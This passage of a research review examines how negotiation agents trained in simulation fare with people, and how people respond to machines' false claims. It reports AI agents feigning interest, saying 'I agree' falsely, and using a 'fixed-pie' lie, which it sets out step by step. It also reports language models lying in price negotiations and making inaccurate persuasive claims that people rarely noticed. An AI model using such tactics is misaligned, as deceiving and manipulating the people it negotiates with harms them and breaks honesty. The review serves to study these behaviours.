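
Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They told the workers that their partner was human, and few seemed to realize it wasn't. The first agent, the baseline, only imitated people. The second was also trained with reinforcement learning against the imitation model. The third had no reinforcement learning but planned each message. It wrote ten drafts, used the imitation model to simulate five continuations of the conversation after each one, and sent the draft with the best expected score. The fourth combined both methods, so it relied on the simulated partner during training and whenever it wrote a message.

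The average scores in the table count a failed negotiation as 0.

| Agent | Average score in simulation | Average score with people | Agreement rate in simulation | Agreement rate with people | Score per deal in simulation | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 7.9 | 6.4 |
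| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% | 8.8 | 8.0 |

The agent with both methods was by far the strongest in simulation, where it beat the baseline by 2.9 points. With people it scored 0.1 points less than the baseline, for a transfer ratio of −0.03. In completed deals alone, it beat the baseline by 2.6 points in simulation and 1.8 with people, a ratio of 0.69. The planning agent had the best average with people, and its ratio over all negotiations was 0.26. None of the four agents matched the 6.0 points that people averaged with each other in the recorded dialogues.

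Lewis and colleagues report that reinforcement learning made their agents outperform the imitation agent in negotiations with humans. This is true of completed deals. The trained agents also did better relative to their partners. The imitation agent finished 1.1 points behind the people it played, while the agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning finished 0.4 ahead. But training rewarded the agents only for their own points, and across all negotiations with people, both agents trained with reinforcement learning averaged fewer points than the imitation agent. Only the agent that used planning without reinforcement learning averaged more.

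The ratio of 0.69 also exaggerates how much skill carried over, because the two averages behind it cover different sets of negotiations. The baseline closed about 77 of every 100 negotiations with people, and the strongest agent closed about 57. The 20 or so extra deals it lost were probably difficult ones, in which both players wanted the same items and the baseline would have settled for a low score. Dropping low scores raises an average. Suppose the baseline had lost another 19 deals worth 3 points each. Its score per deal would have risen from 6.2 to about 7.3 without any better bargaining, and that increase is more than half of the strongest agent's improvement. To account for all of the improvement, the lost deals would have had to be worth less than 1 point each. That seems unlikely, so the agent probably also won better terms.

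Some of the failures may have been misunderstandings rather than walk-aways. If the players misunderstood who got the second hat, for example, their final entries would conflict and they would also score 0. Chawla and colleagues, who later used the same game, found that the two final entries didn't match in nearly 30% of cases. Most of these mismatches were errors that the agent or the person made after the two had agreed, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Similar errors could have lowered all four agreement rates in the earlier study. They are less likely to explain why the strongest agent closed so many fewer deals than the baseline. Lewis and colleagues attributed that gap largely to the agent's aggressive tactics. Its conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the baseline.

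The workers may also have had unusually little to lose by walking away. If Lewis and colleagues paid them as they had paid for the original dialogues, with a flat fee and a bonus only for maximum scores, someone who refused a 4-point deal out of irritation lost points but no money. A person who needs to sell a car might put up with more before walking away.

### Repeating a demand

Lewis and colleagues found that their agents tended to rephrase the same demand in every turn. The imitation partner often gave in, but many people preferred to leave with nothing.

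Repeating a demand could still work on a person when the demand left them something worth having. In the published dialogue where the agent won the book and the hat, the person at first refused and asked for just the book, worth 3 points to them, offering the agent everything else. The agent repeated its demand, and the person took the three balls, worth 6 points in total, which was twice what their own proposal would have brought them.

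In a dialogue that Chawla and colleagues published, the agent lost a very good deal by using the same tactic. The agent valued the book at 8 points, the hat at 2 and the four balls at nothing. The person offered it the book and asked for the hat and the balls, which would have given the agent 8 points and the person 5. The agent asked three times, in nearly the same words, for both the book and the hat, which would have given it 10 points. The person walked away, and the agent got no points.

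The largest losses from insistence appear in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018). He, Chen and colleagues collected 6,682 dialogues in which people haggled over real items from the classified-ads site Craigslist, and trained models to imitate the people. They then trained copies of these models with reinforcement learning against a fixed imitation model, and tested the resulting models on Mechanical Turk workers in Craigslist haggling and in DealOrNoDeal.

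The agents came in two designs. A word-based agent composed its messages word by word, as Lewis and colleagues' agents did. A move-based agent first chose a move, such as proposing $150, and then found a suitable sentence in the human dialogues to express it. Training could change the move-based agent's strategy without damaging its English.

He and colleagues scored Craigslist prices on a scale where the agent's own target is worth 1, the other side's target is worth −1, and the midpoint is worth 0. For a television listed at $275 with a buyer aiming for $192, a price of $192 was worth 1 to the buyer, $233.50 was worth 0, and $275 was worth −1. The gains per deal in the table appear to cover only completed deals, since an agent that closed 22% of its negotiations could hardly average 1.00 if failed ones were included. Workers also rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had behaved like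 a reasonable human.

| Negotiator | Craigslist agreement rate | Craigslist gain per deal | Craigslist human-likeness | DealOrNoDeal agreement rate | DealOrNoDeal average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | −0.07 | 4.3 | 78% | 5.5 |
| Word-based, imitation only | 75% | −0.32 | 3.0 | 70% | 4.7 |
| Word-based, trained for its own gain | 31% | 1.00 | 1.7 | 33% | 2.9 |
| Move-based, imitation only | 84% | 0.06 | 3.3 | 67% | 5.2 |
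| Move-based, trained for its own gain | 22% | 1.00 | 2.8 | 38% | 3.3 |

In DealOrNoDeal, agents trained for gain scored between a third and two fifths fewer points than untrained ones. Their human partners' scores fell even more, from an average of 5.0 points with either untrained agent to 1.8 and 2.3 with the trained ones. These agents did much worse than those of Lewis and colleagues, possibly because He and colleagues left out the regular updates on human dialogues during reinforcement learning.

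The word-based agent's language had deteriorated badly. In the Craigslist task, three sentences made up 81.6% of the messages from the agent trained for its own gain, and it almost always opened by saying that it could pick the item up. Still, the main cause of the lost deals was evidently a refusal to compromise, not this repetition. The move-based agent used sentences that people had written, and workers rated it as considerably more human, yet it closed even fewer Craigslist deals. He and colleagues observed that their imitation partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed.

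Whether training helped on Craigslist depends on how a lost deal is scored. He and colleagues scored it as −1 in training, as bad as accepting the other side's target price. By that measure, the move-based agent's average with people fell from −0.11 to −0.56 after training. The word-based agent's average rose from −0.49 to −0.38, because it had made such poor deals before training. If a lost deal counts as 0, both agents improved, but this treats losing a deal as no worse than meeting in the middle. That might be reasonable for a seller with several other interested buyers, but not for one who has to sell quickly.

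### False agreement and feigned interest

Lewis and colleagues found that the agent combining reinforcement learning with planning sometimes opened with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. They don't report how often those negotiations failed. Planning probably encouraged the habit, because the imitation model would rarely have predicted further haggling after "I agree", so drafts that began that way would have looked more promising than they were.

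Feigned interest worked better. Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which an agent asked for an item that was worth nothing to it and later "compromised" by giving it up. In one example, the players were dividing four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued each hat at 5 points and everything else at nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball, which was worth 2 points to the person. When the person refused, the agent said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person accepted, so the agent scored 10 and the person 6.

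The second offer looked generous compared with the first, although the agent gave up nothing it valued. But the second offer was a good deal for both sides, so a person might have accepted it even if the agent had opened with it. Lewis and colleagues chose the dialogue as an illustration and gave no success rate for the tactic.

One of Chawla and colleagues' published dialogues contains something similar. The agent valued four hats at 2 each, two balls at 1 each and the book at nothing. The person offered all the hats. The agent asked for the hats and the book, and after another refusal the person offered the hats and one ball. The agent replied "i can't do that" and then demanded the hats and at least one ball, which the person had just offered. The person agreed. The agent ended up with 9 points and the person with 7, whereas the person's first offer would have given them 8 and 10. Asking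 for the worthless book may have helped the agent gain the extra point, but so may persistence alone.

These examples fit the earlier prediction that bluffing about hidden values should work best on people, followed by repeating demands and then by falsely saying "I agree". But no study measured the three tactics separately, so the only evidence for this ranking is examples and the researchers' impressions.

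### Learning from a partner that refuses

Chawla and colleagues tested whether changing the simulated partner or the reward would produce an agent that people were more willing to deal with. They trained six agents for DealOrNoDeal, each on about 16,000 simulated dialogues. Each agent then negotiated with 90 to 103 people from the research platform Prolific.

Three of the agents had the usual selfish reward, their own points. The other three had a "fair" reward, adapted from a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

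reward = own points − 0.75 × |own points − partner's points|

With this reward, a split of 8 points to 4 is worth 5 to the agent, and an equal split of 6 each is worth 6. The agent therefore has a reason to give up 2 points to close the gap.

For each reward, the researchers used three training partners: the usual imitation partner, and the selfish and fair agents that had each trained with it. If a dialogue reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides got 0.

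| Agent's reward | Training partner | Walk-aways with people | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Agent's score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 | 6.96 |
| Selfish | Fair | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 | 6.88 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 | 6.54 |
| Fair | Imitation | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 | 6.32 |
| Fair | Fair | 6.0% | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.43 |
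| Fair | Selfish | 5.2% | 5.80 | 5.59 | 6.12 |

The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner lost half as many deals as the one trained with the imitation partner, and it left people about 1.5 points better off. It earned a little less per deal, but the extra deals made up for this, and its own average was 0.32 points higher, a difference well within the margin of error. Chawla and colleagues found no significant differences in the six agents' own scores, though with about 100 conversations per agent, the test could have missed a difference of half a point. The results still suggest that an agent has little to gain from selfish training that leaves its partner so much worse off.

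Training with a fair partner did not work as well as training with a stubborn one. In simulation, selfish agents trained with the imitation or fair partner exploited the fair agents. People walked away most often from the selfish agent trained with a fair partner, though the difference between 24.4% and 19.8% could be chance. A developer who trains an agent with fair partners so that it will behave well could therefore teach it to take advantage of fair people.

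Some of the better agent's success came from finding deals that suited both sides. In one conversation, the person valued only the single book, at 10 points. The agent valued the ball at 5, the book at 2 and each of three hats at 1. It first asked for the ball and the book, then suggested taking the ball and two hats instead. The agent got 7 points and the person got all 10. This agent and its human partners averaged a combined 13.39 points per completed deal, the highest of the six agents.

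Chawla and colleagues also asked people to rate, on five-point scales, how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent. People were clearly more satisfied with the fair agents than with the selfish ones, and liked them more. Among the selfish agents, the one trained with a selfish partner was rated highest on both questions, close to the fair agents. The researchers attribute the differences in satisfaction to people's scores. Scores can't be the only reason, though, because people earned more points with the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner (6.18) than with any of the fair ones (5.59 to 5.87). They may also have disliked its haggling. Conversations with the selfish agents averaged 6.3 to 8.7 messages, compared with 4.4 to 4.9 for the fair agents.

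No transfer ratio is available for these six agents because the study's human test included no agent trained without reinforcement learning. The selfish agent that trained with the imitation partner offers the closest comparison with the work of Lewis and colleagues, since both groups used essentially the same method. Agents trained this way closed 80% of their negotiations in the later study and 67% in the earlier one. Correcting mismatched entries may explain part of the difference, but the workers, the payment and the amount of training also differed.

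### Compromise by rule or reward

He and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They wrote rules for the offers of a move-based agent without reinforcement learning. When haggling over a price, it split the difference between the latest proposals unless an offer was good enough to accept. In DealOrNoDeal, it estimated what the other player wanted and gave up the items that were worth more to that player than to itself.

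This agent closed 75% of its Craigslist negotiations and gained an average of 0.23 per deal, compared with 0.06 for its counterpart without the rules. In DealOrNoDeal, it averaged 5.2 points and closed 72% of negotiations, and people rated it 4.2 out of 5 for human-likeness, not far below the 4.6 they gave other people. A few common-sense rules about compromise thus did better with people in DealOrNoDeal than training on 5,000 dialogues. An agent that always splits the difference is easy to exploit, as the earlier example of the buyer who keeps offering $1.10 shows, but a worker who met it once had little chance to discover the rule.

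In the same study, He and colleagues also trained agents to make the two sides' outcomes as equal as possible, with mixed results. In DealOrNoDeal, the word-based version averaged 5.7 points with people, almost twice as many as the version trained for its own gain. People immediately accepted most of its offers because the offers were reasonable. The move-based version averaged 4.2, while its human partners got 5.4.

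In three of the four comparisons, the agents trained for fairness also left a larger gap between their own average and their partners' than the untrained agents did. On Craigslist, the gap for the move-based agent grew from 0.12 to 0.56, in its partners' favour. A gap between averages is a crude measure, because a deal that favours the agent can cancel out one that favours the person. Even so, the results suggest that tactics learned for fairness can fail to transfer, as selfish ones can. An agent that learns how much to concede to reach an equal result with one partner may concede the wrong amount to another.

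### Who pays for a hard bargainer

In *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018), Sunder, Vig and colleagues had two parties negotiate, without using language, which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause had a positive or negative value for each party, and neither knew the other's values. An offer was six ones and zeros, with a one for each clause to include, and a party accepted an offer by repeating it. The parties had to agree within 30 offers.

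The agents learned by playing half a million games against each other, without imitating people. A neural network decided only how many clauses to change in the other side's last offer, and a fixed rule then picked the changes that helped the agent most. Sunder and colleagues added this rule partly because they worried that, without it, the network would learn policies that suited other programs but not people.

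A selfish agent was rewarded for its own points. A "prosocial" agent received its points only if both sides gained from the contract and no other contract could help one side without hurting the other, and was penalized otherwise. A fifth agent learned to switch between the other four. It usually began selfishly, then became more generous. Sunder's group recruited 38 colleagues to play against all five agents and rewarded them each time they outscored an agent. The scores in the table are fractions of the maximum.

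| Agent | Training partner | Agreement rate with people | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87.4% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 92.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 73.8% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Switching | All four | 88.3% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The selfish agents beat people in 45% and 50% of all games. The published figures are higher, at 61% and 68%, because they leave out failed negotiations. The selfish agents scored hardly better than the prosocial agents, and they looked strong mainly because their human opponents did badly.

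In simulation, the selfish agent trained with a prosocial partner scored 0.73 and reached agreement with that partner in 92% of negotiations. With people, it reached agreement in only 72%, and its score fell to 0.61. The agents sent only offers, so strange phrasing or rudeness cannot explain the lost deals. The payment scheme may have contributed, because a person about to lose a game on points gave up no reward by refusing the contract.

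The same uneven pattern appears in the DealOrNoDeal experiments. Lewis and colleagues' strongest agent averaged about the same score with people as their baseline agent did, but the people's average fell from 5.8 points with the baseline to 4.2 with the strongest agent. In Chawla and colleagues' study, the selfish agent that trained with the imitation partner scored 0.4 points less than the fair agent that trained with the same partner, while the people who faced the selfish agent scored a full point less than those who faced the fair one. A hard bargainer makes up for some of its lost deals by taking more in those that remain. The other side gets nothing when the negotiation fails and often a smaller share when it succeeds. A developer who measures only the agent's average score could therefore conclude that training had no effect with people, when it had made them considerably worse off.

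### Better results in Catan

The most encouraging result for training in simulation comes from *Settlers of Catan*. In a study by Keizer and colleagues, experienced players each played one game against three copies of the same program. The study used 62 games in which the person had tried to trade. An evenly matched person would win 25% of the time, so a lower human win rate means a stronger program. Four of the five programs used the same strategy for everything except trading.

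| Program's method of trading | Games | Human wins | Average human victory points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 17 | 5 (29.4%) | 8.4 |
| Hand-written rules with persuasion | 15 | 4 (26.7%) | 7.5 |
| Imitation of human trades | 9 | 4 (44.4%) | 8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 6.5 |

Persuasion here meant adding an argument to a trade offer, for example that accepting it would give the other player the wheat they needed for a settlement. Keizer and colleagues report that persuasion improved the program's results against people, but the win rate improved so little that one more human win against the persuasive program would have reversed the difference. Victory points also improved with persuasion, though chance could explain that difference too. Programmers wrote the arguments by hand, so the result is weak evidence about persuasion that an agent learns in simulation.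 The fifth program used the same kind of persuasion with a weaker strategy for the rest of the game, and people beat it in 7 of 10 games, so good arguments apparently matter less in Catan than knowing where to build.

The reinforcement learning program had trained against the program that imitated human trades, and in simulation it won 41.6% of its games against that opponent, well above the expected 25%. People won only 2 of their 11 games against the reinforcement learning program, compared with 4 of 9 against its training partner. This difference is consistent with successful transfer, but with so few games it could easily be luck, and Keizer and colleagues say their sample is too small for strong claims. Even the low human win rate of 18.2% implies only a small advantage for the program, because its three copies shared the remaining wins and each won about 27%, slightly more than the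 25% expected of an equal player.

Training might transfer better in Catan than in DealOrNoDeal for two reasons. First, the program learned only which of 70 possible trades to offer, and when to accept, reject or counter an offer, based on the board and its own resources. It could not threaten, lie about its needs or say "I agree" when it didn't. Like Efstathiou and Lemon's honest agent, it presumably learned mostly which resources to ask for, which is useful against any opponent. Second, a refusal does less harm in Catan. A player who dislikes an offer of clay for ore can turn it down and keep playing, and the program can make another offer on a later turn.

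## When do people believe or punish a machine's false claims?

People who walked away from agents trained in simulation may have been reacting to a greedy offer, a strange message or a false claim. Researchers can separate these causes more easily when they write an agent's tactics themselves or tell a language model what to do. In such studies, people rarely noticed false claims they could not easily check, and they accepted a greedy offer more readily when a lie made it look fair. They punished greed when they could see it, and they seem to punish it more readily when it comes from a machine. Researchers know much less about how people react after they discover a lie.

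### A lie that makes a greedy offer look fair

Negotiators often assume that the other side wants exactly what they want, so that one side can gain only if the other loses. Psychologists call this the fixed-pie bias. In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson designed a lie to exploit it.

In one example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Every piece of fruit is worth $5 to the man. Each apple is worth $10 to the woman, and she doesn't want the oranges. If both are honest, the fair deal gives her two apples and him the rest, so each gets $20 worth of fruit. Suppose she claims that she likes all the fruit equally. An even split of $15 each now looks like the best they can do, and she offers to take the apples and leave him the oranges. He gets $15 worth and thinks she does too, but her share is worth $30 to her. Compared with the honest deal,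 she gains $10 and he loses $5.

Gratch and colleagues express this as an optimization problem. The liar looks for the false preferences that would bring it the most real value while the resulting deal still looks efficient and gives the liar no visible advantage. When the two sides rank several goods available in equal amounts, the liar does best by claiming the partner's own ranking. For example, five divisible goods might be worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the liar and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the partner. An honest fair deal gives each side 10.5 points. With the lie, the liar gets 12.75 and the partner gets 7.5, half of the goods' total value to the partner.

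The lying agent first has to learn its partner's preferences, so it asks questions such as "Do you like apples better than oranges?" and claims to feel the same way as the partner. This commits it to the lie from the first question. An agent that claims to love apples before learning that its partner doesn't want them must either take the apples or admit that it lied. In simulations with a truthful partner, lying earned the most once the agent knew the partner's whole ranking, but an honest agent sometimes did better with a moderate number of questions.

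Gratch and colleagues then tested the lie on 75 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit, imagined being one of the negotiators, and decided whether to accept the opponent's offer. Everyone saw the same offer, which favoured the opponent. Only the opponent's statements about its own preferences varied. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

| What the opponent said about its preferences | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer | Satisfaction | Trust in the opponent |
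|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to share the worker's preferences | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Told the truth | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| Said nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

Trust hardly varied, although acceptance rates differed by 30 percentage points. Workers who refused the honest opponent apparently didn't think it was dishonest. Its truthful statements showed them that it was keeping far more than half of the value. People can therefore refuse out of anger at an offer without distrusting what the other side has said.

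An honest negotiator would have little reason to make such a greedy offer, so the comparison overstates the advantage of lying. If the same acceptance rates applied to the basket of apples and oranges, the woman would earn $26.40 on average by lying, $17.40 by making the greedy offer honestly, and up to $20 by honestly proposing the fair deal. Lying would still earn the most, about a third more than the fair deal, but an honest greedy offer would earn less than a fair one.

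The workers had no real money at stake in the deal and couldn't question the opponent. A suspicious partner could have tested the woman's claim by proposing the reverse deal, in which he takes the apples and she takes the oranges. If she really liked all the fruit equally, she would have no reason to object. Nazari and Gratch acknowledge in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations* that the theory's assumptions might not hold in real negotiations, and they compare the theory with a large collection of face-to-face negotiations between people.

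### The same lie in a live negotiation

The lie also worked when people could argue back. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest between agents from several universities. Each agent had one ten-minute negotiation with each of up to 25 people. The two sides divided four kinds of item and could both gain by trading, because they valued two of them differently. People could make offers, express emotions, state their preferences and send messages from a limited, ready-made set.

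An entry called LyingAgent used the fixed-pie lie and a friendly manner. It scored 9.64 points more than Pinocchio, the organizers' honest baseline agent, and won the prize for points. The lie may not explain the whole difference, because Pinocchio made offers only in reply to the person's offers and gave items away fairly. A more active honest agent might also have beaten Pinocchio.

Some of the data do connect LyingAgent's success to its lie. When people had told it a lot about their preferences, it could make many offers without hurting its score, but when they had told it little, making many offers went with a much lower score. People could have lied about their own preferences, but few did, so LyingAgent got the information it needed to mislead them.

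The runner-up, Cena, scored 6.86 points more than Pinocchio through open aggression. It began by demanding 90% of the total value, made tough statements, showed negative emotions and conceded slowly. The gap between Cena and LyingAgent was small enough to be due to chance, so the contest doesn't show that lying scores higher than aggression. Aggressive DealOrNoDeal agents provoked many walk-aways, so Cena did better than one might expect, possibly because it conceded faster in the last three minutes, while those agents tended to keep repeating their demands.

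After the negotiation, people used a seven-point scale to answer how satisfied they were with the agreement, how much they liked their opponent, and whether they would negotiate with it again. Mell and colleagues combined the answers into a likeability score. Pinocchio, the honest agent, scored highest. Wotan came second, 1.18 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. Elphaba came third, 1.47 points below Pinocchio. LyingAgent ranked below both, so the people it lied to gave it a score at least 1.47 points below Pinocchio's.

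In the fruit study, the lie made people happier with the deal, but the comparison was different. Gratch and colleagues compared a liar with an honest opponent that made the same greedy offer, while the contest compared a liar with an honest agent that made fair offers. A lie can make a bad deal more attractive but still less attractive than a good one, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The people who met LyingAgent may also have suspected it of lying, but the likeability score didn't include a question about the agent's honesty.

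Cena became less likeable the more messages it sent, while the more conciliatory Wotan became more likeable. If people had disliked Cena only for its demands, the number of messages would have mattered less. This is only a correlation, but people may react badly to rudeness as well as to greed and dishonesty.

### False facts that people didn't notice

People can in principle check a factual claim, unlike a claim about how much someone likes apples, but they seem to be poor at noticing when an AI system gets its facts wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a language model or a human tried to change the person's mind about a British policy issue. The language models shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who included four world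 champions.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the factual claims from each conversation and check them against the web. They also asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and this suspicion was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally strongly associated with people changing their opinion.

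The number of claims may be one reason. The models made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. That left people about 23 seconds to check each claim, including the time they needed to read and answer messages. When the researchers limited the models to messages of human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims per conversation and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against an AI.

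Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly assign which conversations would contain false claims, so these results don't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones. A model may, for example, make more errors on subjects that people know little about, where they would also be easier to persuade. The near-zero correlation is stronger evidence that people's sense of having been lied to is a poor guide to whether they were.

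In most of these conversations, people lost nothing if they were misled. In the last experiment, they could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, a language model increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers increased it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to use concrete facts about what donations achieve, so the result shows that a machine's text can persuade people to give away real money, but it doesn't show that false claims can do the same.

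Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading would do little to help someone who had already signed a contract, because a negotiator needs the other side to believe a claim only until the deal is done.

People are probably more guarded in bargaining than in these conversations, because they know the other side wants their money. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot became less persuasive when people learned that it was trying to persuade them. An accuracy check passed 95.7% of the chatbot's claims, so people were mostly discounting true information. Knowing about a motive can make people more cautious in general without necessarily helping them pick out false claims.

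### Students against a language model

Language models now bargain well with people, but it is unclear how much bluffing contributes. In *PieArena*, business students who were finishing a negotiation course sold a property to OpenAI's GPT-5. The model got an average of 60.3% of the surplus over 68 sessions. The sessions were balanced for who spoke first and whether the model had extra planning software. In a job negotiation with several terms, the model got 46.2%, which was not reliably different from half.

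GPT-5 therefore did better when only the price was at issue, which is also when language models often lie most. When *PieArena* matched models with each other, another language model judged how often they lied. By its count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 50.4% of negotiations about price alone and 23.3% of those with several terms. For o4-mini-high, the rates were 46.8% and 6.4%. *PieArena* attributes this to price negotiators arguing mainly from costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side can't check.

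*PieArena* gives lie rates only for negotiations between models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 beat the students by lying about such things. The students did better in the job negotiation, possibly because they had just been coached for it. In the games between models, lying more than the other side was weakly associated with getting more of the surplus. Going from equal lie rates to the largest possible gap went with a gain of only about 3 percentage points.

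The students seldom punished GPT-5 by walking away. They reached a deal in 92.7% of the job negotiations, about the same as in the property sale. But since we don't know how often the model bluffed or how often the students noticed, we can't tell whether they tolerated bluffing.

Other recent work also leaves open how people respond to a machine's bluffs. Liang and Xu describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers bargained with suppliers played by a language model. The model reproduced many patterns of bargaining between people, but it behaved stably only when given explicit guidance about its minimum profit. To measure the effect of bluffing, researchers would have to let people bargain for money with a model that bluffs about its limit in some randomly chosen negotiations and doesn't mention it in others, while making the same offers in both. No published experiment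 seems to have done this.

### A seller whose record the buyer can see

Lies are riskier when the other side later finds out the truth and can adjust. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this with a repeated selling game in GLEE, a public competition. In each of 20 rounds, the seller knows whether the product is good or bad and decides whether to recommend it. The buyer sees only the recommendation and decides whether to pay, but can learn from the results of earlier purchases.

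Some dishonesty can be worth tolerating in this game. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the products are good, that a good product is worth *v* to the buyer and a bad one nothing, and that the price is *c*. The seller recommends every good product and a fraction *q* of the bad ones. The share of recommended products that are good is then *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). Following the recommendations is worthwhile if this share times *v* is at least *c*, or

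*q* ≤ (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*v*/*c* − 1)

The right-hand side, *s*, is 0.5 if half of the products are good, a good one is worth $15, and the price is $10. The buyer should then stop trusting a seller that recommends more than half of the bad products. If a good one is worth $30, *s* is 2, and the buyer makes money even by buying everything.

In more than 7,000 games, Galat and Rizoiu randomly assigned their sellers to recommend none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the bad products. Where *s* was at least 1, sellers that recommended everything made sales in 80.7% of rounds, compared with 61.3% for honest sellers. Where *s* was below 1, recommending everything reduced sales by 6.7 percentage points. This was a mild punishment, because a perfectly rational buyer would have stopped buying from such a seller altogether.

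The buyers also took time to react. In the first round, they bought 78% of the time from a seller that recommended everything. By the sixth round, this had fallen to 46%, the same as for an honest seller. Much of the advantage therefore seems to have come from buyers who hadn't yet learned how far to trust the recommendations. Wording made no detectable difference. A plain "Yes" or "No" sold about as well as a full recommendation, and more persuasive language did slightly worse, though possibly by chance.

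In a later adjustment that was not a randomized test, Galat and Rizoiu found that recommending everything worked poorly when *s* was between 1 and 2, where buyers could still profit from following the recommendations, but by less. It would make sense for people to tolerate a dishonest seller only while they are making a good profit. However, the buyers in GLEE include both people and programs, and Galat and Rizoiu report no separate results for people. The experiment is better evidence for how detection can work over repeated sales than for how strongly people react.

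### Refusing a machine's unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, a responder who turns down 2 units out of 10 loses those 2, and the proposer loses 8. In *A Selfish Chatbot Still Does not Win in the Ultimatum Game* (Beaunay, Jacquet and Baratgin, 2022), 62 people played a version with counter-offers through a chatbot and 30 played it face to face. The other player followed a random, selfish or rational strategy. People lowered their offers more readily when they faced the selfish strategy through the chatbot. Beaunay and colleagues conclude that a few lines of text can convey selfish intentions without facial expressions or tone of voice.

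Chatbots may get this treatment partly because people feel freer to punish a machine. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how appropriate others would find various ways of dividing money. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the general norm instead of their own opinion. They considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than one from a person. When the recipient could not refuse, they also judged divisions made by a language model to be less appropriate than those made by a person, although they considered the same division best in both cases.

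Niszczota and Antoniou start from a model in which breaking a norm has a psychological cost. For someone whose behaviour falls short of the norm, it is

utility = *x* − *γ*(*c* − *c*\*)²

Here *x* is the money the person receives, *c* is how cooperatively they behave, *c*\* is how cooperatively the norm requires them to behave, and *γ* is how much they care about the norm. Because the gap between *c* and *c*\* is squared, falling twice as far short of the norm brings four times as much guilt. If people think the norm requires less cooperation with a machine, they should feel less guilt about refusing its offers and refuse more of them.

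Niszczota and Antoniou measured norms, not actual refusals, but they cite two experiments from 2025 with similar findings. Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded more before accepting an offer from a language model. Borthakur and colleagues found that people were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI system than from a human, and reported more negative emotions afterwards. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a low offer from a machine may look like an attempt at exploitation, since people can use machines to avoid blame for a selfish decision.

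In a standard ultimatum game, the responder sees the full offer, so there is no statement to distrust. A responder who rejects 2 units out of 10 would do so even if they knew the proposer was perfectly honest. High refusal rates in this game are therefore not evidence that people detect a machine's lies. The fruit study suggests that people may instead believe them, since they often refused the greedy offer when they knew the truth but seldom did when the opponent lied.

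### Knowing that the partner is a machine

People who know they are dealing with a machine seem to become more cautious even before it has done anything wrong. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports on a study in which more than 3,000 people played five economic games. One was the trust game, where a player can send money to a partner, the money multiplies on the way, and the partner decides how much to return. Sending less shows that a player expects less in return, but not whether they would believe a partner that said "I can't go below $30."

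Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was human, so their results may overstate how persuasive a clearly labelled machine would be. But they cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may be less willing to risk money on a machine's goodwill but still believe its factual claims. If so, people would reject some offers from a negotiation agent that identifies itself as a machine, but it might still be able to mislead them almost as well.

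Labeling the agent as a machine would probably matter most when its offer is visibly greedy, since people already consider it acceptable to refuse a machine. When a lie makes the offer look fair, as in the fruit study, people see no unfairness to react to, even with a label. The label could still help indirectly by making them ask more questions, but the studies of labels and norms did not measure this.

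### When there is more to lose

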